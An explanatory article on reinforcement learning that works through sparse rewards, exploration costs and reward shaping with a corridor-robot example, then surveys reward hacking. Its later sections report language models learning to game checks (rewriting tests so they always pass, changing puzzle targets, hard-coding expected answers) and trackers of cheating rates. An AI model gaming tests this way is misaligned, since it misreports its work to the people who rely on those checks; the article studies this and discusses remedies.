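# Reward hacking and sparse rewards in real-time reinforcement learning: the trade-off between shaping, computation and learning speed

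## What do reward, learning speed and real time mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its later scores, without being shown the right decisions. The method became widely known through games, especially in 2015, when a system named DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and beat human players at a number of them. Engineers now also use it to train walking robots, route traffic through computer networks and tune the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

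### A robot in a corridor

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. For example, a robot might move along a straight corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, and its goal is cell 10. Every 50 milliseconds it moves one cell left or right; if it tries to move left from cell 0, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The fixed interval of 50 milliseconds is the tick of this environment. Reaching the goal earns +10 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move earns 0.

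Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms, and they all fit the corridor. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the number of the cell. The actions are left and right. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and the reward is the number that arrives after each move. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

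G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor it is 0.99. A robot that walks straight to the goal collects its +10 on the tenth move. The first reward in the sum isn't discounted, so the robot's return is 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.14. A robot that takes one step back on the way arrives on the twelfth move and gets 10 × 0.99¹¹, or about 8.95. Discounting therefore gives a higher return for reaching the goal sooner, even though the reward there is the same.

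The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0, only the next reward would count. At γ = 1, arriving after ten moves would be no better than arriving after ten thousand. As a rule of thumb, Murphy interprets γ = 1 − 1/T as giving the agent an expected lifetime of about T steps. By that rule, γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps, which take the robot five seconds.

### How the agent learns from a reward

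Q-learning is one of the simplest ways for an agent to learn a policy. It works with action values. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows a given policy from then on. Under the best policy, moving right from cell 0 has a Q-value of 9.14, while moving left wastes one tick against the wall and has a Q-value of 9.04. An agent that knew these values for every cell would only have to pick the action with the larger value each time, even when the gap is small.

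At the start the agent knows none of them. It fills a table with guesses, usually zeros, and corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the move led to, and "max" picks the highest entry in the table for that state. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old guess and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best move now available. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update.

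Suppose the table holds only zeros, η is 0.5, and the robot happens to step from cell 9 to the goal. The reward is 10, and the episode ends, so there is no next move to count. The entry for "right in cell 9" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5, halfway to its correct value of 10. In the next episode, the robot steps from cell 8 to cell 9. This move brings no reward, but the entry for "right in cell 9" is now 5, so the entry for "right in cell 8" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.99 × 5 − 0) = 2.475. Murphy shows the same process in a grid of three cells, with a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 appear in successive episodes, each one cell further from the goal.

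When Q-learning stores its values in a table, they provably converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers the learning rate suitably. The agent must therefore sometimes take an action that looks worse than another. A common method is to act at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best.

Most practical problems have too many states for a table (every possible camera image, for instance), so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. The guarantee then no longer holds, and learning can become unstable.

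The update needs only a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the record can come from any policy. This matters a good deal for speed, because the agent can store old records and learn from them repeatedly. Methods that can do this are called off-policy. On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy has just done, and discard the data after a few updates.

### The reward and what it stands for

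The designer of the corridor robot might want it to deliver a parcel to the far end. The agent has no access to this true objective. Instead, it trains on a proxy reward, a substitute for the true objective, and receives +10 when the robot enters cell 10, with or without a parcel. The two agree as long as the parcel is bolted to the robot, but if it can fall off, a high return no longer proves that the parcel was delivered. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective.

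A proxy can diverge from its objective even in ordinary engineering. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives an invented example in which a learned controller divides a company's network traffic between two links. Under heavy load, the learned controller earns a reward of 18.7, compared with 14.2 for the hand-written controller already in use. But the delay that 95 per cent of the traffic stays under rises from 19.5 to 31.8 milliseconds, which breaks the company's delay guarantee. The reward formula included delay among other factors, but gave too little weight to the slowest traffic. Bista advises measuring the quantities that motivated the reward separately from the reward.

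Rewards also differ in how often they give the agent useful feedback. A sparse reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad only rarely, for example only at the goal. The +10 in the corridor is sparse because nine of the ten moves on the best route earn the same as a bump against the wall. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Giving the robot +1 for each cell it moves towards the goal and −1 for each cell it moves away would be dense, since every move to the right would score better than every move to the left from the first tick.

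Frequent rewards are not enough on their own; they have to be informative. A designer could give the robot a reward of −1 on every tick until it arrives, but moving left or right would then give the same reward at every cell except the last, so the robot would have no more information about which way to go than before.

### Three ways to measure learning speed

One method learns faster than another if it uses less of some resource to reach the same level of performance. Three resources are commonly measured, and papers do not always make clear which one they use.

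Environment steps count how often the agent acted. A method that needs few of them is sample efficient; *Learning to Play* (2026) says such a method "gets the most out of every sample". Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the world, in minutes or days. Computation is the amount of processing, which engineers often express in hours of work for one graphics processor. Computation and wall-clock time differ when several machines share the work. A thousand processors running for one minute do as much processing as one processor running for nearly seventeen hours.

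Two made-up methods for the corridor robot show how the measures can give different rankings. Method A uses 200 milliseconds of computation per step and learns the task in 20,000 steps. Method B uses 5 milliseconds per step and needs 100,000 steps. Carrying out a move takes 1 millisecond in a simulator and 50 milliseconds on the real robot. We assume for now that the robot stands still while the computer works.

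| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Computation | 67 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Wall-clock time in the simulator | 67 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wall-clock time on the real robot | 83 minutes | 92 minutes |

Method A needs fewer steps than the other method but much more computation. Which one is faster in real time depends on where the training takes place. In the simulator, steps take almost no time, so needing fewer of them doesn't make up for A's extra computation. On the real robot, each step takes fifty times as long, and A is slightly faster.

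Algorithms can trade computation for data through the updates-to-data ratio, the number of times the agent updates its neural network for each new step of experience. A higher ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, but the updates must happen one after another, so it also takes more wall-clock time, as *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) points out. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found this trade-off predictable for three off-policy algorithms. The data and computation needed for a given performance lay on a curve governed by the ratio, so knowing how much of one was available made it possible to predict how much of the other the agent would need.

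PPO, an on-policy method, has for years been the usual choice for training robots in simulation. It uses data inefficiently, but this hardly matters when simulators produce steps quickly. Off-policy methods need fewer steps but have tended to make more updates per step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, instead made updates less frequent. Their off-policy method runs 1,024 simulations in parallel and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new steps, using a larger network and larger batches of data to get more from each update. A humanoid robot trained this way walked on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, against about 3 hours with PPO. For climbing stairs, the times were about 4 hours and nearly 20. On simpler machines, such as four-legged robots and grippers, the two methods were roughly equal. The best ratio of updates to steps depended on whether experience or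 computation was scarcer. In simulators that ran one copy at a time, where experience came in slowly, Kim and colleagues raised the ratio to one update per step.

An agent can learn faster in real time even if its steps take longer. The agent in *MIRA* (2026) occasionally queries a large language model for guidance, and waiting for the answers slightly increases its average step time. It still reached a return of 0.5 sooner in wall-clock time because it did less fruitless exploration.

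A gain on one measure does not always require a loss on another. Some agents learn a world model, a simulator of their environment, and use it to plan ahead, which tends to reduce the number of steps they need but adds computation to each one. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also learns to predict what happens next, but does not use those predictions to plan. Across a varied set of control tasks, it learned in fewer steps and less time than Newt, a recent planning agent. The measures do conflict, but how severely depends partly on how good the available methods are.

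### Two meanings of "real time"

In the table above, the robot stands still while the computer works. Most reinforcement learning theory is based on the same assumption. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) calls this turn-based, because the environment pauses while the agent chooses an action, as in chess. Researchers can often make the assumption hold, at least approximately, by stopping the simulator or by using a policy that computes each action in negligible time.

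In real-time control, the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Ramstedt and Pal model this by giving the agent exactly one time step to choose, so that an action computed from one state takes effect in the next. If a corridor robot needed a full tick to decide, it might observe cell 3, but its previous move would carry it to cell 4 before its decision was ready. This does little harm in an empty corridor, but if people were walking through it, the robot would be acting on their old positions. The inference delay is the time between observing a state and having an action ready for it, and whether it matters depends on how fast the environment changes. Bista gives the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough to reroute network traffic every five seconds but too slow to schedule radio transmissions less than a millisecond apart. The corridor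 robot would need two ticks for each decision with such a policy.

Software companies have begun to use the same phrase for something else. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI model called Composer, releases a version of the model to its customers, turns their responses into rewards, and retrains the model on them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that a new version can be released as often as every five hours. "Learning from deployment" is a clearer name for this practice, because "real time" here refers to how soon the policy changes, whereas in real-time control it refers to how soon the next action has to be ready. The time scales also differ greatly, since five hours is 360,000 ticks of the corridor robot.

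### The three-way tension

Rewarding the corridor robot only at the goal keeps the reward close to the true objective, but the robot learns slowly. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but the robot can collect them without ever reaching the goal. Frequent rewards can also come from a curiosity bonus, which the agent generates for itself when it meets something new or surprising. The designer then doesn't have to mark out the route, but the bonus can hold the robot's attention on things unrelated to the goal. The bonus also takes computation, and the environment moves on every 50 milliseconds whether or not the robot's next action is ready.

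## Why does learning slow down when rewards are rare?

A sparse reward slows learning in two ways. The agent first has to find the reward, and until it does, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. It then has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. How long each step takes depends heavily on the environment.

### Finding the reward by chance

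Suppose the corridor robot starts with all its Q-values at zero and earns +10 only at the goal. No move changes any value until the robot first reaches cell 10, so it goes left or right at random. Getting from cell 0 to cell 1 takes two moves on average, because half its moves from cell 0 are into the wall. Getting from cell 1 to cell 2 takes four, because the robot may move back to cell 0 first. Each further cell takes two more moves than the one before, so the whole journey takes an average of 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 moves, or 5.5 seconds. For a goal n cells away, the average is n(n + 1) moves, or roughly n².

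Now suppose that every move to the left sends the robot back to cell 0, so it can reach the goal only through an unbroken run of moves to the right. Let E(k) be the average number of moves it takes to get k moves to the right in a row. The robot must first get k − 1 in a row and then one more, but that last move fails half the time and sends it back to the start. Therefore E(k) = 2 × (E(k − 1) + 1), which gives E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2.

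| Distance to the goal | Ordinary corridor | Corridor with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 110 moves (5.5 seconds) | 2,046 moves (1.7 minutes) |
| 20 moves | 420 moves (21 seconds) | 2,097,150 moves (29 hours) |
| 30 moves | 930 moves (47 seconds) | 2,147,483,646 moves (3.4 years) |

The two corridors have the same reward, which is equally rare along the best route, and they differ only in how much a wrong move sets the agent back.

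Search can take extremely long even if a wrong move sets the agent back only one step. In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, Koenig (1997) analyses an environment in which two of the three actions in each state lead one step back and the third leads one step forward. With 21 states in a row, a random walk takes 4,194,240 moves on average, about twice as many as in the corridor with resets. In *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Whitehead (1991) shows that, for a class of regular environments, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the environment once more than half of the moves that change the distance to the goal increase it. Whitehead expects this to be common in practice, and gives the example of a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random.

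### Passing the value back

Simple Q-learning passes the value back only one cell per episode, so reaching the goal once does not teach the robot the route. If the robot always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random, the value takes ten episodes to reach cell 0.

In the ordinary corridor, those ten episodes take 485 moves on average. The agent uses 110 of them to reach the goal for the first time, so credit assignment takes more than three times as long as finding the goal. In the corridor with resets, the ten episodes take 4,117 moves, and about half of them are spent reaching the goal for the first time.

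Storing old records and learning from them again can shorten the second delay considerably. If the robot replays its first successful episode from the last move to the first, all ten "right" entries on the route rise above zero in one pass. But replay does not shorten the first delay, as Koenig points out. Until the robot has reached the goal, every record has a reward of zero and a next state worth zero, so repeating the update gives zero again.

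### A penalty for every move

Whitehead proposed shortening long searches with outside help, such as a critic who watches the agent and comments on its moves. Koenig and Simmons showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that a much smaller change was enough, and gave a fuller analysis in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996). They studied an agent that has to reach a goal in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and with all its Q-values at zero.

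A designer can give the agent +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, or −1 for every move and nothing extra at the goal. With discounting, both rewards make the shortest route the best policy. But with the goal reward, the agent walks at random until it first reaches the goal, and the average number of moves this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, n. With the penalty, the number of moves is at most proportional to n³, even in the worst case.

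The penalty lowers the value of actions the agent has already tried, but it gives no information about which way the goal lies. In the corridor with resets, for example, both actions in cell 0 start at 0. Suppose the robot goes left first and hits the wall. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, the value of "left" becomes −1 + 0 = −1. "Right" is still at 0, so the robot takes it next and arrives in cell 1. That move also gets a reward of −1, and the values in cell 1 are still 0, so "right in cell 0" becomes −1 as well. If the robot now goes left, it returns to cell 0, where the best value is −1, so "left in cell 1" drops to −1 − 1 = −2. The next time the robot is in cell 1, it will go right, because that action is untried and still at 0.

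A value of −5 in this table means that the goal is at least five moves away. The robot always heads for where the goal could still be closest. As it searches an area without success, the values there fall until another area has a higher value. Even if the robot goes left every time two values are equal, it reaches a goal 20 cells away after 325 moves, or about 16 seconds, whereas the random walk takes 29 hours on average.

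If the robot instead counted how often it had tried each action and chose the one with the lowest count, it could still take exponential time, as Koenig shows. Claude Shannon used this method in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse in a maze. In a corridor with resets where the only action in the first of 21 cells is to go right, it can need 1,572,862 moves. A count records only what happened in one cell, whereas a Q-value also depends on the values in the next cell. The penalty works because credit assignment starts before the agent has found any reward, passing back the information that a region has yielded none so far.

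The n³ bound rests on several assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, does not change over time and has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach the goal from every one of them.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and no two actions in a state lead to the same place. (A looser condition also works: the total number of actions may grow no faster than n².)
- The agent keeps a separate table entry for each action in each state, uses a learning rate of 1 and always takes the action with the highest value.

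The bound also covers only the first arrival at the goal. Learning the shortest route can take longer.

No method that starts without knowledge of its environment can avoid a worst case that grows as n³, where n is the number of states. *Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, describes an environment where any such method may need n³/6 − n/6 moves, or 1,540 for 21 states. But more computation can reduce the number of moves in some environments. Their Q-learning agent only compares the values in its current state before it acts, which takes very little time. They also considered an agent that builds a map as it goes and uses it to find the shortest known path to the next untried action. If both agents break ties in the same way, the one with the map never needs more moves. In one environment with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 moves, while the agent with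 the map needs at most 3,974. However, the agent with the map spends longer computing between moves.

### Why starting values matter

The penalty works only because the Q-values start at zero. Every real outcome is negative, so a starting value of zero makes untried actions look better than they can be. Starting the Q-values higher has the same effect without changing the reward. Koenig proves that the n³ bound also holds for an agent that earns +1 only at the goal, provided that all its Q-values start at 1. An optimistic start can be undone, however. The table below shows how a Q-value in the corridor changes after the robot's first unsuccessful move, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 1.

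| Reward | Starting values | Value after one unsuccessful move | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 at the goal | 0 | 0 | Random |
| +10 at the goal | 10 | 9.9 | Prefers untried actions |
| −1 per move | 0 | −1 | Prefers untried actions |
| −1 per move | −100 | −100 | Random |

In the last row, the update gives −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, so the robot receives a penalty on every tick and its table still doesn't change. Whether a reward is too sparse to learn from therefore can't be read off the reward alone. It also depends on the agent's starting values and on the structure of the environment, since in an ordinary corridor even a random walk finds the goal within seconds. (Starting values can also do the same work as one kind of reward shaping, and the penalty per move returns below in robot tasks where the aim is to finish in minimum time.)

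Optimistic starting values can confuse comparisons between methods. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) proposes an exploration reward that is never positive, so zero starting values made its agent optimistic by accident. The paper also tests two competing agents with optimistic starting values. They explored better with these values, but still less efficiently than the new method, so optimism explained only part of its advantage.

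### Where the guarantees stop

In a deterministic environment, the agent learns what an action does by trying it once. If outcomes are partly random, a good action can turn out badly the first time, and the agent's estimate of its value may fall so low that the agent never tries it again. Lim and DeJong (2005) discuss this problem, known as sticking, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*. They show that with optimistic starting values and a small enough constant learning rate, any single update is unlikely to push an estimate far below the true value.

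In one experiment, the agent could reach an easy goal worth 1 or a harder one worth 10. Agents with low starting values soon settled on the easy goal, even though they acted at random 10 per cent of the time. They took longer to find the better policy than an agent that moved entirely at random, while an optimistic agent, which started with high values, was exponentially faster. But when there was only one goal, an agent with low but non-zero starting values learned somewhat faster than the optimistic one, whose high estimates took many updates to come down. Other researchers have since proved polynomial bounds for random environments. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online list of such results, includes a 2006 method that needs experience only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

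Even a polynomial bound is of little use if there are too many states. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a row of bits that the agent flips one at a time until they match a target pattern. It receives −1 for every move until it succeeds. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, and an agent searching through them will practically never see any other reward. In their experiments, DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states.

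Optimistic starting values are also less reliable in a neural network. In a table, an entry keeps its starting value until the agent tries that action, but each update to a network can shift its estimates for states and actions that the agent has never tried. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained ten small networks that all began with high outputs. After a little training on a few data points, their outputs elsewhere varied widely, and there was no way to predict whether they would stay high. Standard networks also start with outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. If one action is worth 0.1 and another 1, an agent that starts from zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate will repeat whichever it tried first.

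Rashid and colleagues' solution is to keep the optimism outside the network. When the agent chooses an action or updates a value, it uses

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

where N is the number of times the agent has tried action *a* in state *s*, and C and M set how large the bonus is and how quickly it fades. For an untried action the bonus is C, whatever the network has learned elsewhere. On tasks with sparse rewards, this agent did better than a DQN agent that only received extra reward for rarely visited states. But it needs a count, and in an environment of camera images almost every state is new. Some method has to decide which images are similar enough to count as the same state, and the original guarantee does not cover that decision.

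### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight experience replay, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets an agent learn more from failed attempts. If the corridor robot sets out for cell 10 and ends up in cell 4, it has still shown how to reach cell 4. The method stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once as a success at reaching cell 4. The agent takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about nearer goals can help it reach more distant ones. With hindsight experience replay, DQN solved the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits. A simulated robot arm learned to push a box, slide a puck to a target and lift a box almost perfectly, whereas the same algorithm without relabelling learned none of the three tasks. For lifting, however, the researchers had to start half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. The method requires an off-policy algorithm,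 because the relabelled records come from attempts at other goals, and it needs a way to tell which goal any given state would satisfy. It also still relies on the agent getting somewhere useful by chance. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal through random exploration falls exponentially if the goal is too far from the start, which leaves the agent with only failures to learn from. In the corridor with resets, a robot that never gets past cell 6 can become very good at reaching that cell but has no experience of the cells beyond it.

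## How can an agent score well without doing its task?

The simplest way to speed up the corridor robot's learning is to reward progress towards the goal. Suppose the designer keeps the +10 at the goal and adds +1 for each step towards it, with nothing for a step away. The first move to the right now earns a reward, so the robot no longer has to find the goal by chance. Walking straight to the goal gives a discounted return of about 18.7, with 9.56 from the ten steps and 9.14 from the goal.

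But the robot can earn more by never arriving. If it steps right, then left, and repeats this for ever, it gets +1 on every other tick:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The best policy returns about 54.1. It walks to cell 9, collecting +1 at each step, and then moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9, one step short of the goal.

A larger prize at the goal would solve the problem only if it was worth about 49 or more. The discount factor matters too. With γ = 0.9, the loop returns only 5.3 and the walk returns 10.4, so the robot goes to the goal. Once γ passes about 0.956, the best policy switches from arriving to looping. A designer who raised γ so that the robot could learn about a more distant goal might therefore create the exploit by accident. Taking away 1 for each step back removes it, because the loop then returns only about 0.5. (Potential-based shaping, the subject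 of the next section, turns this into a general rule.)

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, since part of every circle leads towards the goal.

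In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, using the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. On average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players without completing the race. The researchers had assumed that a high score meant a good race, and had not added any reward to speed up learning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions similar loops in three Atari games, where an agent repeatedly collected the same small reward.

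### Two definitions of a hackable reward

These examples are easy to recognise, but it is harder to define what makes a proxy reward unsafe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies in pairs. They call a proxy hackable if there is any change of policy, from π to π′, that raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward:

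J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The corridor reward is hackable because switching from the walk to the loop raises the proxy return from 18.7 to 50.3, while the true return, which counts only the +10 at the goal, falls from 9.14 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. No set of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

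This changes if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it always cleans only the kitchen, which gives a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. If it instead tosses a coin and cleans only the attic on heads and only the kitchen on tails, both returns average 0.5, so the proxy return has risen while the true return has fallen.

The same thing happens with almost any proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best and worst policies, and each scores every policy from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the scores differ in between, a policy might score 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy half the time and the worst policy the other half scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to this mixture raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The only proxies that avoid this problem are those that rank all policies exactly as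 the true reward does, and those that give every policy the same return, from which the agent learns nothing.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that make a fresh random choice at every step. It still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, or only those that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, however, some useful proxy always passes.

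A proxy that fails this test may still work well in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever come across either of the two policies that make it fail.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a more practical standard, based on a reference policy such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it tends to rise and fall with the true reward (a correlation, r, above zero) on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

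The corridor reward is hackable by this definition too. If the reference policy is a robot that moves at random, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the moves it makes is about 0.84 (counting the time after arrival as zero reward). This robot's true return is about 4.3, because it eventually reaches the goal by chance. The robot that maximises the proxy never reaches the goal and has a true return of 0.

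Whether a policy counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also depends on the reference policy. A robot with a true return of 5 would not count, because it would beat the random reference policy, even though walking straight returns 9.14. The definition therefore identifies training that made the policy worse than the reference, but it can miss training that achieved much less than it should have. It suits a designer who already has an acceptable policy and wants to know whether to replace it.

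### More capable agents and misspecified rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on when reward hacking occurs. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each flawed in a plausible way, for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights, some replaced one factor with another, and one measured the right thing in only part of the environment. The researchers then trained agents on the proxies and varied how capable the agents were, mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

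Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there so that the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

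Such a sudden change is hard to predict from smaller agents because they show no sign of it. The best policy in the corridor also changes suddenly. It reaches the goal at a discount factor of 0.955 but never at 0.957.

Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward rose with more training, then fell. In the traffic task, agents that could set their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. The COVID agent's true reward also fell slightly when it had more accurate infection data. Better sensors and finer control can therefore make a flawed reward more harmful.

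Bad proxies do not fully explain these results. In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward, even in agents that had learned to exploit the difference. The merging task was an exception, where speed, the proxy, correlated negatively with short journeys, the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a clear positive correlation in a similar task because they measured it on cars that drove as people do, so the correlation depends on how the cars are driven.

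Researchers can also disagree about which objective in these experiments is the true one. For Pan and colleagues, the insulin agent's true objective was to keep the patient's costs down, and the proxy rewarded good health. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulator but made health the true objective and cost the proxy. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no lasting harm. In Riverraid, for example, an agent rewarded for staying alive without shooting also scored more points as its network grew, because it passed more checkpoints.

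### Hacking a sparse reward

Rewarding only the final result would have prevented the corridor loop, but it does not prevent reward hacking in general. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a puzzle in which they combine a set of numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second file contains the test that checks the answer. The model can edit both. It earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if not, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. This reward is sparse because the model learns only at the end whether the test passed.

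A model can earn the reward of 1 by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, without showing the model the result. They counted an attempt as reward hacking if it passed the test without solving the puzzle. This definition is narrower than the two above because it applies to single attempts, not whole policies.

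When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a common extra step, first training the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 per cent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked when it could not find an answer.

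After this step the models still hardly cheated, but several started within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. By the final evaluation, two of the larger models were cheating in more than 96 per cent of attempts. Some models gave up correct methods they had already learned. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, saw the same examples and almost never cheated, so a few bad examples do not always have this effect.

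The imitated examples also influenced how the models cheated. A model that had seen o4-mini's cheats rewrote the test almost every time, while one that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target. The cheating carried over to other programming problems, where the models instead wrote code that returned the expected answers to the tests they could see. Among one model's solutions that passed those tests, the share of cheats rose from 4 to 41 per cent.

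An agent that rewrites its test interferes with the measurement itself, unlike one that loops in a corridor. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this environment-level exploitation. They contrast it with cases where a model only exaggerates a feature that tends to score well, such as the length of its answers. Making a reward sparser can stop an agent from repeatedly collecting small rewards, but it doesn't protect the test from an agent that can edit it.

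### How often trained models cheat

Other researchers measure how often trained models cheat on tasks. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this and other risks. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

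Such figures depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 again did well compared with its rivals, but its cheating rate was 11 per cent, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports. Grok's was 78 per cent. The figures also depend on how researchers detect cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any step that breaks a task's rules and uses another AI model to look for such steps. It treats its figures as minimum estimates because that model can miss some.

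These rates describe how trained agents behave, not how they came to behave that way. Gray Swan believes that models often learn to cheat in training because they are rewarded for passing checks, and the Countdown-Code results show that this can happen. A low rate could come from better rewards, cleaner examples, or later training against cheating. A model can also learn new exploits after its release if it keeps learning from its users, as Cursor's Composer does.

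### Remedies and what they need to know

Designers use a proxy reward because they cannot write down the true one, so every remedy for reward hacking has to get some information about the true objective from a source other than the proxy.

| Remedy | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Remove cheats from the example data | A reliable check of every example, once, before training |
| Penalise cheating | A way to detect it throughout training |
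| Stay close to a reference policy | An acceptable policy, and an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the true reward under it |
| Repair the reward | Judgements about which of two attempts is better, and a policy to compare against |
| Train for the worst plausible reward | The same as for staying close to a reference policy |

Khalifa and colleagues took one of the models that had cheated most and tried both removing cheats from its example data and penalising cheats. Removing them worked best. The model then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy.

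The penalties reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three brought cheating below 20 per cent while the model kept improving at the puzzle, and larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to touch the test reduced cheating faster but harmed its puzzle-solving much more, and under the stricter instruction it stopped solving puzzles altogether.

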